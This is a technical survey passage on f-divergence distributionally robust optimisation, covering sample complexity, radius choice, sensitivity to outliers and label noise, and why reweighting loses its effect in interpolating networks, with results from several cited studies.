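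In August 2026, Aigner-Horev and colleagues settled the question for the zero-one loss and every order above 1, up to logarithmic factors. Their bounds use the VC dimension d, which measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers by the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. If the family contains a perfect classifier, the number of examples needed to bring the worst-case error down to ε grows in proportion to d times the larger of

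- 1/ε, the ordinary requirement
- ρ^(1/(k−1)) / ε^(k/(k−1)), which for chi-square is ρ/ε²

(A further term depends on how certain the learner wants to be of success.)

Suppose the company wants a worst-case error of 1% at a chi-square radius of 0.5. The filter's ordinary error p must then satisfy p + √(p(1 − p)) = 0.01, so p must be about 0.01%. When a perfect classifier exists, the amount of data needed to reach a given error rate is inversely proportional to that rate. The company therefore needs about a hundred times as many labelled messages as it would for an ordinary error of 1%, for example a million instead of ten thousand.

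Under KL the same goal is unattainable in practice, because a worst-case error of 1% at a radius of 0.5 requires an ordinary error of about one in 10²⁴. KL balls magnify rare errors far more than chi-square balls do. At this radius, a classifier that makes one mistake in a million has a worst-case error of 0.1% under chi-square and 5% under KL. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the exact data requirement for KL as an open problem, and suspect that it may grow faster than any fixed power of 1/ε.

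The relative increase in data is smaller when no classifier in the family is perfect. Ordinary learning already needs data in proportion to 1/ε² to get within ε of the best classifier's error, and a chi-square ball multiplies this by roughly 1 + ρ. In both cases, choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Training on the worst-case objective doesn't reduce the extra data needed for a low worst-case error.

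### Choosing a radius

Duchi and Namkoong consider how to choose f and ρ an important open question, and they offer two rules of thumb. In the first, the user sorts the training data by the outcome to be predicted, divides it into five equal groups and holds back a fifth of each. The user then trains models with various settings and keeps the one with the lowest loss on its worst held-back group.

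The second rule is to choose settings using a small extra sample from a group that the model probably handles worse than average. In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong used 1,000 training examples and 100 extra ones from such a group. The chosen settings also did well on a different, rarer group that never appeared in training, with little loss of average performance.

Both rules compare the models' performance on particular groups, so they use information about the likely shift that the ball doesn't contain. The worst-case error over the ball can't be used to choose the radius, because it rises with the radius until it saturates, and at any fixed radius it ranks the trained models by their ordinary error. Hu and colleagues suggest treating the radius as a trade-off between accuracy on the training distribution and sensitivity to shift, but for a version of the method that reweights whole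 groups, not for the full ball.

Li and colleagues have a more formal account of the trade-off. They bound a robust model's excess loss on the actual deployment distribution, meaning its loss there minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve there. Their bound is the sum of four terms:

- L times the distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest distribution in the shift set, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as an example moves
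- the amount by which the worst case over the set exceeds the ordinary loss, for the model that is best on the training distribution
- the difference between the lowest achievable losses in training and in deployment
- the error from having only a finite sample

The first term, which measures coverage, shrinks as the radius grows and reaches zero once the set includes the deployment distribution. The second term, which measures conservatism, grows with the radius. Li and colleagues note that earlier bounds of this kind only got worse as the radius grew, so they did not show the benefit of a positive radius. If the size of the coming shift is known but its direction isn't, they recommend setting the radius to that size.

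Their theorem is for Wasserstein sets, which measure a shift by how far examples have to move, so it doesn't directly apply to f-divergence balls. It also assumes a loss that changes gradually as an example moves, but the zero-one loss jumps. Better coverage also doesn't guarantee a better model. In Li and colleagues' simple example, the robust decision is the same as the ordinary one at every radius below 1. Until the set reaches the deployment distribution, each increase in the radius adds as much to the second term as it subtracts from the first.

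### Shifts that the set leaves out

An f-divergence ball can be too wide and too narrow at the same time. For KL, chi-square and every Cressie–Read divergence of order above 1, no radius is large enough to include inputs that the training data lack, such as messages in Portuguese. For these divergences, f grows faster than any straight line, so putting any weight on such inputs makes the divergence infinite. For a filter with a 10% error rate, a chi-square ball of radius 4.5 includes a deployment in which the filter gets every message wrong, but excludes one in which only one message in a million is in Portuguese.

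Kuhn and colleagues list the exceptions:

- reverse KL, which measures the divergence of P from Q instead of Q from P
- total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event
- the Neyman chi-square, which likewise swaps P and Q in the usual chi-square
- Cressie–Read divergences of order between 0 and 1

In all of these, the slope of f levels off, so placing probability on new inputs adds only a finite amount to the divergence. With total variation, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move 10% of the probability to any inputs.

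Researchers usually exclude new inputs from these balls too, but allowing them wouldn't make the worst-case error more useful for choosing classifiers. For any filter, the adversary could invent a message and give it a label the filter doesn't predict. At a total variation radius of 0.1, every filter's error rate would still rise by ten percentage points, up to the limit of 100%. This would now be true even of filters that make no errors in training.

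Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, try to include new inputs without admitting arbitrary ones. They use a generative model, which learns to produce data resembling its training examples. The adversary can adjust the model's parameters as long as the model's reconstruction loss on the original data stays below a limit, which also limits the reverse KL divergence. In tests on forecasting and image classification, they report better results on shifted data than with earlier robust methods based on generative models. The method protects only against shifts to inputs that the generative model can produce, so a generative model trained on English and Spanish messages may be of little use for Portuguese.

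A classifier can still work on inputs outside the ball if the patterns it has learned hold there, which is how the linear models in Duchi and Namkoong's simulation could do well on a group missing from the training data. The worst-case bound does not guarantee good performance outside the ball.

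## Does training on a smooth loss avoid the result?

Training on a smooth loss only partly avoids the result. The theorem about counted errors doesn't cover surrogate losses, but Hu and colleagues proved two other theorems about the classifier that robust training produces with these losses. With unlimited data and an unlimited choice of models, it makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With a finite training set and a real model, ordinary training could have produced the same classifier by using a loss that penalises bad mistakes more heavily.

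### With unlimited flexibility

Theorem 2 describes an idealised learner who knows the true training distribution and can choose any function of the input. It also assumes that f is differentiable and that the loss is classification-calibrated and treats the labels symmetrically. A loss is classification-calibrated if minimising it over all possible functions gives the Bayes classifier, which predicts the most probable label for every input. The logistic loss (cross-entropy with two categories), the hinge loss, the exponential loss and cross-entropy with many categories all meet both conditions on the loss.

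Under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees that robust training yields the Bayes classifier of the training distribution on inputs to which the adversary gives positive weight. At least one solution agrees with the Bayes classifier on all inputs. With KL and a bounded loss, the adversary gives every input positive weight, so every solution agrees with the Bayes classifier everywhere.

The proof is by contradiction. Take the joke from the previous section, which staff marked harmless nine times out of ten, and suppose that the robust filter calls it harmful. The filter is the best response to the adversary's distribution, so "harmful" must be the joke's more common label under that distribution. This means the adversary gave each copy marked harmful more weight than each copy marked harmless. But a filter that calls the joke harmful has a higher loss on the copies marked harmless. The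 adversary could raise the loss by shifting a little weight back to them, and because f is convex, making the weights more equal would not increase the divergence. This contradicts the assumption that the adversary's weights were the worst case.

Robust training does change the filter's confidence. Suppose every message, like the joke, has a 10% chance of carrying the less common label. Ordinary training gives the more common label a probability of 90%. In a chi-square ball of radius 0.5, the adversary can raise the share of less common labels to 40%, so the robust filter gives the more common label a probability of only 60%.

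| | Ordinary filter | Robust filter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the commoner label | 90% | 60% |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Worst-case cross-entropy | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Worst-case error | 40% | 40% |

Robust training has lowered the worst-case cross-entropy by a third without changing any predictions. If the less common labels made up more than about 15% of the data, the adversary could make the two labels equally common, and the robust filter would give each a probability of exactly 50%. Its predictions would then depend on how it breaks ties.

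### Steeper losses

No real learner has unlimited flexibility or knows the true distribution. Theorem 3 drops both assumptions. It covers any finite training set and any model that can be trained with gradients, including deep networks. The loss must be differentiable, and the model must output a single number, as in two-category classification or regression.

Theorem 3 states that any stationary point of robust training (a setting of θ where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some steeper loss. One loss is steeper than another if its slope equals the other's slope multiplied by a non-constant factor that never falls as the loss rises.

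The proof has three steps:

1. The gradient of the worst-case loss is a weighted average of the gradients on the individual examples, with the adversary's weights held fixed.
2. The adversary never gives an example with a lower loss more weight than one with a higher loss, since swapping the two weights would raise the average loss at no cost in divergence. It can also give equal weights to examples with equal losses. The weight is therefore a non-decreasing function of the loss.
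3. Multiplying the slope of the original loss by this function defines a steeper loss, and ordinary training with that loss has the same gradient at this θ.

In the ten-message filter, for instance, the adversary's chi-square weights were 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75 on messages with cross-entropy losses of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1, so each weight is 2.5 times the cross-entropy. The slope of the steeper loss is the slope of the cross-entropy multiplied by this weight, so the steeper loss is 1.25 times the square of the cross-entropy.

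The steeper loss depends on the radius, the data and the solution itself, so nobody can write it down before training and use it in place of the adversary. A stationary point need not be the best solution, but it is for linear models with a convex loss, because both problems are then convex.

Hu and colleagues also show that the steeper loss is convex and calibrated if the original loss is convex, calibrated and a function of the margin (the model's output, with its sign flipped when the prediction is wrong). The result also requires the adversary to give positive weight to an example on the decision boundary. KL always meets that condition, but CVaR fails it when the misclassified examples make up more than a fraction α of the data, because an example on the boundary then gets no weight. When the condition holds, robust training is ordinary training with another convex, calibrated surrogate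 loss, so its target is still the best classifier for the training distribution.

### The KL case

For KL, the steeper loss has a simple form. In the dual formula, fix the parameter λ, which Hu and colleagues call γ, and choose the best η. The worst-case loss becomes

γ ln E_P[ exp(loss/γ) ] + γρ

The logarithm is an increasing function and γρ doesn't depend on the model, so minimising this is the same as minimising the average of exp(loss/γ). The logistic loss at margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). With γ = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm:

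exp(loss) = 1 + e^(−m)

This is the exponential loss plus a constant, so robust training on the logistic loss at γ = 1 is the same as ordinary training on the exponential loss, the surrogate that the boosting algorithm AdaBoost minimises.

The table compares how hard one example pulls on the model under each loss, measured by the size of the slope.

| Margin | Probability given to the correct label | Pull, logistic loss | Pull, exponential loss |
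|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 148 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The logistic and exponential losses are almost identical for messages that the filter classifies confidently and correctly, but they differ on its mistakes. Under the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the margin is about twice as large for a message at margin −5 as for one on the boundary, and its magnitude never exceeds 1. Under the exponential loss, the gradient is 148 times as large at margin −5 as on the boundary, and under the squared cross-entropy from the chi-square example, it is about 14 times as large.

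When training uses a fixed radius ρ, γ changes with the losses so that the divergence always equals ρ. A larger radius means a smaller γ, which makes the influence of bad mistakes grow even faster.

### Neglected groups and wrong labels

A model with limited flexibility can't fit every example, so changing these pulls changes which examples it gets right. Suppose a fixed rule gives every message a harm score, and training chooses only the score above which the filter marks a message harmful. Consider two training sets of 100 messages.

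- *Wrong labels.* There are 60 harmless messages with a score of −3, 20 borderline harmless ones at −1 and 18 harmful ones at 2. Two more harmless messages, at −5, carry the label "harmful" by mistake.
- *A dialect.* There are 80 harmless messages at −4 and 15 harmful ones at 2. Five more harmful messages are in a dialect that the rule underrates, and score −1.

The table gives the thresholds that minimise the logistic loss (ordinary training) and the exponential loss (robust training at γ = 1). The robust thresholds are exact solutions for KL balls with radii of about 0.56 for the wrong labels and 0.01 for the dialect.

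| Training set | Ordinary threshold | Robust threshold | What the ordinary filter gets wrong | What the robust filter gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.52 | −1.68 | nothing | the 20 borderline messages |
| A dialect | −0.89 | −1.18 | the 5 dialect messages | nothing |

In both cases robust training lowers the threshold because a few messages labelled "harmful" have high losses. This helps the dialect group, which ordinary training had neglected, but when the labels are wrong it spoils a perfect filter because of two labelling errors, and the robust filter's output still doesn't match either wrong label. The training algorithm can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the losses.

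None of this contradicts the theorems. With the wrong labels, robust training lowers the worst-case cross-entropy from about 1.7 to 1.3 but raises the filter's rate of disagreement with the training labels from 2% to 22%. The worst-case error also rises, as it must when the ordinary error rises. The theorems don't guarantee an improvement for any particular group, so robust training can help or harm one.

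Hu and colleagues found the same mismatch between loss and errors on real data. They trained linear models with a KL radius of 0.5 on eight standard data sets and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Four of the eight are shown here.

| Data set | Average cross-entropy, ordinary → robust | Worst-case cross-entropy, ordinary → robust | Error rate, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.33 → 0.65 | 1.28 → 0.69 | 15.3% → 15.4% |
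| Blood | 0.52 → 0.69 | 1.04 → 0.69 | 22.4% → 26.7% |
| Satimage | 1.01 → 1.26 | 2.54 → 2.15 | 25.2% → 30.8% |
| MNIST | 0.35 → 0.59 | 1.96 → 1.38 | 10.0% → 11.5% |

Robust training lowered the worst-case cross-entropy on all eight datasets, so the optimisation worked. The error rate rose on all eight, though the rise on Adult was within noise. The worst-case loss on Adult and Blood was 0.69, which is ln 2, the loss of a two-category classifier that gives both labels a probability of 50% whatever the input. On Blood the average loss was also 0.69, so the robust model's probabilities were close to 50%. Its predicted labels then depended on tiny differences from 50%, which may be why its error rate had a standard deviation of 5 points across the splits, against 0.7 for ordinary training.

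Hu and colleagues also measured the highest error rate that a shift in the mix of classes alone could cause. Robust training reduced this rate from 62% to 54% on Blood but raised it from 40% to 48% on Satimage.

### Testing the outlier explanation

Hu and colleagues suggested that outliers might explain the poor error rates, but they didn't test this. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested it in *DORO*. They first trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases from COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Both CVaR and chi-square training gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down from one pass through the data to the next while their robust losses fell steadily.

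Zhai and colleagues then removed likely outliers by training an ordinary model, deleting the 200 cases with the highest loss, and repeating this five times. On the remaining 4,049 cases, robust training became stable and accurate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they deleted about a fifth of the data and some of those cases were probably just hard. In a more convincing follow-up test, they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, so they knew which labels were wrong. Ordinary training got slightly worse, while both robust methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

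To limit the effect of outliers, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) adds one step to robust training. In each batch, it drops the small fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies CVaR or chi-square training to the rest. The user has to guess ε, which should be at least the true share of outliers.

Zhai and colleagues prove that this limits the damage. For losses without extreme tails, as the fraction ε of bad data falls, the remaining harm shrinks nearly in proportion to ε for CVaR but only about as fast as √ε for chi-square, and no method can improve on these rates. When 1% of the data is bad, √ε is ten times as large as ε, so chi-square training is inherently harder to protect from bad data.

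They compared the methods on COMPAS and two larger data sets. CelebA has about 163,000 photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. CivilComments has about 269,000 online comments, and the task is to recognise toxic ones. The table gives the lowest accuracy among several named groups, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
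| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| Chi-square | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-square with trimming | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in every comparison, but the gain is clear only on COMPAS and for CVaR on CelebA. In the other comparisons the intervals overlap, and for chi-square on CelebA the difference is only half a point.

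Average accuracy followed a different pattern. On COMPAS, ordinary training averaged 69.3%, chi-square 67.9% and chi-square with trimming 69.6%, so trimming reversed the whole drop. On CivilComments, trimming raised CVaR from 89.1% to 90.5%, still short of the 92.0% for ordinary training. On CelebA, ordinary training averaged 95.0%, against 83.9% for chi-square and 82.2% for chi-square with trimming. Outliers therefore don't account for the 11-point drop under chi-square training on CelebA. Much of that drop may come from moving the decision boundary towards the worst group, which gained 14 points.

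The clearest benefit was in stability. Zhai and colleagues measured how much the test accuracy on CelebA varied over the course of training.

| Method | Standard deviation of average accuracy | Standard deviation of worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| CVaR with trimming | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Chi-square | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Chi-square with trimming | 1.6 | 13.0 |

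Outliers therefore cause some of the instability, but probably not all of it, because both methods varied more than ordinary training even with trimming.

All of these accuracies depend on group labels, which f-DRO is supposed not to need. Zhai and colleagues chose α, ε and when to stop training by checking worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They tried several ways of choosing without group labels and found none satisfactory. Stopping at the best moment also inflates the reported accuracy of an unstable method, because its accuracy has more peaks to choose from. In a different set-up, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports much lower worst-group accuracies on CivilComments, 23% for CVaR and 25% for chi-square training.

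Theory recommends α = 0.008 for protecting the smallest group in CelebA, which makes up about 0.8% of the data, but the methods did best with α between about 0.1 and 0.3. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the CelebA data is noise. If those examples have the highest losses, they would fill more than half of the worst 0.8%, and a CVaR model with α = 0.008 would learn mostly from noise.

Trimming also relies on the loss alone, so, like robust training, it can't distinguish wrong labels from a rare group. In the threshold example, dropping the 2% of messages with the highest losses removes both wrong labels and restores a perfect filter. In the other training set, dropping 5% removes the whole dialect, and the filter again misses all five messages. The guarantee that Zhai and colleagues prove for the worst group reflects this problem, because it includes a term of 3/α × √(ε/(1 − ε)),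 multiplied by the typical size of the loss. For a group of 10% (α) and 1% noise (ε), the multiplier is about 3. For the smallest CelebA group and 0.5% noise, it is about 27, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

### Recent work on contaminated data

More recent papers treat bad training data and later distribution shift as separate problems that call for opposite responses. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, distinguish contamination before training from shift afterwards. A sensible method should reduce to ordinary outlier-resistant learning when there is no shift, and to ordinary robust training when there are no outliers. They warn that f-divergence sets could be counterproductive when the data are contaminated, because these sets amplify extreme points. Their own method uses a Wasserstein set instead,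 so it is an alternative to f-DRO and does not fix it. When an adversary has corrupted a fraction ε of the training data, the method estimates the true robust objective to within an error proportional to √ε. This result covers linear models with convex losses whose slope is bounded.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that predict the time until an event. According to the paper, f-DRO handles shifts between hidden groups but may fail when the data also contain outliers.

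*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) trains on the best-case distribution in the f-divergence ball instead of the worst. This gives less weight to examples with high losses, on the assumption that they are more likely to have wrong labels. The mathematics is nearly the same as for f-DRO, and the only real difference is the assumption about what a high loss means.

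In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) trained with both worst-case and best-case KL reweighting and used validation data to choose between them, because an example with a high loss may be mislabelled or merely rare. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones. KL reweighting alone hardly changed the error rate, which was 25.1% with ordinary training and between 24.4% and 26.0% with reweighting, depending on the validation data. For models predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the error rate was 49.0% without reweighting and 49.2% with it.

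### When the smooth loss is what matters

Defenders of f-DRO can reply that classification error isn't always the right measure. In regression, where the model predicts a quantity, people usually train and test on the same loss, such as the squared error. Hu and colleagues accept that robust training may then work as intended, because it lowers the worst-case value of the loss that users care about.

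The drawback is again sensitivity to outliers. If the adversary's weights are proportional to the loss, as they were for the ten-message filter, the steeper version of the squared error is the fourth power of the error. A data point whose error is ten times the typical size then pulls on the fit a thousand times as hard as a typical point, instead of ten times as hard. Hu and colleagues advise users to make sure the data contain no outliers before using f-DRO for regression.

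Theory that handles label noise and distribution shift together is at an early stage. *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (Li, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) studies squared-error training with a chi-square penalty when some labels are wrong, for a model with one artificial neuron. Li and colleagues call their work a preliminary exploration. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) describes the 2024 paper as the only earlier work to deal with both adversarial label noise and distribution shift, and extends the analysis to shifts between groups, still for one neuron.

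The same defence applies to classifiers when people use the probabilities, not just the predicted labels. A company might block a message automatically if the filter is 95% sure it is harmful, but send it to a human moderator if the filter is only 60% sure. An overconfident filter would then block messages that a moderator should have checked, even when its most likely label is right. If the share of less common labels in the example rose from 10% to 40%, the robust filter's 60% would be exactly right and the ordinary filter's 90% would be much too high.

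That protection is real, but it doesn't make the filter calibrated. A calibrated filter is right about 60% of the time when it assigns a probability of 60%. Without a shift, the robust filter in the example is right 90% of the time at that probability, and its average cross-entropy is two-thirds higher than the ordinary filter's. The company gains from the robust filter only if a shift of roughly the kind it protects against occurs.

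The image experiments by Hanselle and colleagues offer some support. KL reweighting reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 15.9 percentage points to between 13.4 and 14.2, with little change in the error rate. The search mostly chose worst-case reweighting but could also choose the best-case version, so this was not a pure test of f-DRO. The worst-case guarantee cannot explain the improvement, because corrupted photographs are new inputs and lie outside any KL ball around the clean ones. Mixup, a simpler method that trains on blends of pairs of images, reduced the gap further, to between 4.6 and 10.7 points.

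## What happens in networks that fit all their training data?

If a network fits its training data perfectly, robust training can't reduce its training loss any further. When the loss is zero on every training example, the average is zero under every reweighting, so the worst-case loss is zero at any radius. Cross-entropy and squared error can't be negative, so no model can do better on either the robust or the ordinary objective. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace this observation to a 2014 paper by Wen, Yu and Greiner. The observation applies to surrogate losses as well as the zero-one loss.

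Large networks often have far more parameters than training examples, which lets them fit every label, a situation researchers call interpolation. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, but it can get so close that the adversary can add very little to the average loss by reweighting the examples. Suppose training continued until every loss in the ten-message filter had shrunk a thousandfold. At a chi-square radius of 0.5, the adversary would choose the same weights as before, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the losses. It would still double the average loss, but only from 0.0004 to 0.0008, and the filter would get all ten messages right.

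This can happen only if the labels are consistent. No filter can have zero loss on a joke that staff marked harmful in some copies and harmless in others. The argument also applies only to the training data. Many parameter settings can fit the same training set, and some may do better than others after a shift. Robust training could still be worthwhile if it led to one of the better ones.

### Why the weights drop out

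Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that under certain conditions both methods lead to the same model. They study a broad class of methods called generalised reweighting. At each step t, such a method gives example i a weight qᵢ(t), with the weights summing to 1, and moves the parameters to reduce the weighted loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η × Σᵢ qᵢ(t) × (gradient of the loss on example i)

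Here η is the step size. Ordinary training keeps the weights equal. Importance weighting fixes unequal weights in advance, usually to give rare groups more influence. In f-DRO the weights change as the adversary responds to the model. The class includes CVaR, chi-square training and DORO, which trims outliers.

The simplest result is that when a linear model with squared loss fits all its training data, giving some examples more weight does not change the model that training ends with. For example, suppose a filter adds up one number per word, with each number starting at zero, and is trained to score "free prize" as 1 and "hello" as −1. Any two numbers for "free" and "prize" that sum to 1 fit the first message, but each training step changes both by the same amount, so they end at 0.5 each. Giving that message ten times the weight makes the numbers rise faster, but they still stop at 0.5.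 If deployed messages contain "prize" without "free", they score 0.5 whichever message training emphasised.

The general proof works the same way. Each example can move the parameters only along the direction of its own input, and its weight affects only how far they move. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable from the starting point by such moves fits all the labels. Any reweighting method whose training error goes to zero must converge to those parameters, even if its weights keep changing.

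A very wide neural network behaves almost like a linear model, because each parameter barely moves during training. Zhai and colleagues prove that for any test input of bounded size, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted and ordinary networks shrinks to zero as the layers get wider.

### Classification losses

The logistic loss reaches zero only in the limit, so the parameters of a linear classifier keep growing and only their direction converges. Under ordinary training, it converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin on any training example as large as possible for parameters of a given size. Wang and colleagues explain that weighting the examples doesn't change this, because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies don't move the maximum-margin boundary. Zhai and colleagues extend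 the result to weights that change during training.

The cause is the shape of the loss. At a large margin m, an example's influence on training is about e^(−m). An example with ten times the weight has the same influence once its margin is larger by ln 10, or about 2.3. This difference is large when margins are around 5 but negligible when they are around 500. In the previous section's examples, the steeper losses that robust training produces for KL and chi-square also have exponential tails, so they lead to the same boundary.

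To check the theory, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They compared ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO, which trains against the worst of several named groups. With squared loss, all three methods produced the same parameters. With logistic loss, they ran 10 million passes through the data, until the loss was too small for the computer to represent. Even then, the reweighted models' parameter vectors, scaled to length 1, differed from the ordinary model's by about 0.06, so training can take a very long time to reach the theoretical limit even with six images.

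### Does the proof cover f-DRO?

The proof for classification covers less of f-DRO than the definition of the class suggests. It requires every example's weight to stay above some positive level, and the proof that training reaches the limit also requires the weights to converge. CVaR violates the first condition whenever it gives zero weight to examples with low losses. Chi-square training can also give zero weights, and DORO does so by design. The result for linear models with squared loss still holds, because it only requires the training error to reach zero. The experiment didn't include CVaR or chi-square training, so it doesn't show whether the classification result extends to them.

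The other assumptions are also strong. The networks must be fully connected and extremely wide, their output weights must start at zero, and training must continue indefinitely. The linear approximation leaves out how ordinary networks learn new features as they train. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the limits of assuming very wide networks and no early stopping, but argue that stopping early doesn't reliably fix these methods in real applications.

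### Regularisation and early stopping

A penalty on large parameters can keep a network from fitting all its training data, so that the weights on training examples matter again, but only if the penalty is strong enough. For very wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the average training loss ends below ε, the outputs differ from those of ordinary, unpenalised training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. In the digit experiment, all three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty strength of 0.1. At a strength of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three models differed.

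The corresponding guarantee for the logistic loss is much weaker. The predictions are guaranteed to match those of a fixed maximum-margin model wherever that model's margin is above a threshold, but lowering the training loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the threshold by only about a third.

The best-known evidence on regularisation is from 2019, when Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared ordinary training with group DRO on three data sets:

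- Waterbirds has 4,795 pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 show waterbirds on land.
- CelebA is the set of face photographs used to test DORO, where the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 pictures.
- MultiNLI has about 206,000 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, so a model can come to rely on them.

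With standard settings, both methods correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. The table gives their test accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary → group DRO | CelebA, ordinary → group DRO | MultiNLI, ordinary → group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | not reported |
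| Early stopping | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO made almost no difference until something stopped the network from fitting all its training data. On Waterbirds, however, it produced a gain of 17 points at standard settings. Two networks can both fit the training data and still differ on new data, so the theory is at best approximate for networks like these.

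The strong penalty was 1,000 times the usual strength on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds. Alone, it lowered ordinary training's accuracy on the worst group, because a network that can't fit everything gives up accuracy on small groups to do well on average. On Waterbirds, the penalised ordinary network classified only 36% of the worst group's training pictures correctly, compared with 98% for the penalised group DRO network. The group DRO network still classified 99.1% of all the training pictures correctly, so a penalty can have a large effect without lowering average training accuracy much. For the language model used on MultiNLI, stronger penalties didn't help, but early stopping did.

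With early stopping, group DRO lowered average test accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points. These are good results, and they show that robust training can work in a large network that doesn't fit all its training data. But group DRO needs group labels and its adversary can only change the mix of groups, so the results don't show whether an f-divergence ball would work as well.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain how weights can help early in training even if they make no difference at the end. They trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Under ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but took until step 183 to separate the two rare ones. With more weight on the rare digits, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

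In the paper's simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the label data. Distinctions between common classes are stronger than those between rare classes by roughly the square root of the imbalance, so when the imbalance is ten to one, the model learns them about three times as fast. Suitable weights equalise the speeds, although the weighted and unweighted models eventually reach the same solution. These weights are fixed and based on known classes, whereas an f-DRO adversary has to infer from the losses which examples need more weight, and early in training losses may be high for many reasons.

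### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues argue that the weights cancel because the usual losses have exponential tails, not because the network fits all the data. They propose a loss that falls like 1/m^α at large margins m (this α is unrelated to the one in CVaR). With α = 1, an example with ten times the weight of another needs a margin about 3.2 times as large before the two affect training equally, and this ratio holds however large the margins get. The final boundary of a linear classifier therefore depends on the weights.

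They prove that this can matter a lot when two classes form separate clusters and one class is much rarer in training but equally common in deployment. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier has an error rate of at least one in eight. With the new loss, the error rate can approach zero as the data grow, if the rare class gets a weight of about the cube of the imbalance ratio. At a ratio of ten to one, that weight is about 1,000, while standard importance weighting would use 10.

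They also trained neural networks until they fit all the training data, using 2% of CelebA and a set of cat and dog pictures with ten cats for every dog. The table shows accuracy on balanced test data. The stronger weights are the standard weights raised to the power of 2 for CelebA and 1.5 for the cats and dogs.

| Loss | Weights | CelebA | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 79.6% | 60.5% |
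| Cross-entropy | standard | 79.3% | 57.8% |
| Cross-entropy | stronger | 78.7% | 57.4% |
| Heavy-tailed | none | 78.5% | 56.4% |
| Heavy-tailed | standard | 80.7% | 60.4% |
| Heavy-tailed | stronger | 82.7% | 63.0% |

Weights helped with the heavy-tailed loss but not with cross-entropy. But the practical gain is smaller than the gap between the two losses when both are weighted. On the cats and dogs, the best heavy-tailed result beats unweighted cross-entropy by only 2.5 points. On CelebA, ordinary cross-entropy with the stronger weights and early stopping gave 85.1%, better than any result in the table.

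In a separate comparison on CelebA, again without early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 43% with cross-entropy, 60% with cross-entropy and group DRO, and 67% with a heavy-tailed loss and group DRO. Discarding examples until the groups were equal in size gave 72%, but this varied widely between runs.

In f-DRO, a heavier tail lets the weights affect the final model, but the adversary still chooses those weights from the losses. When a network fits all its training data, the losses differ only slightly between examples it already gets right, and those differences may have little to do with which groups it will perform worse on after a shift.

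### Fine-tuning and retraining the last layer

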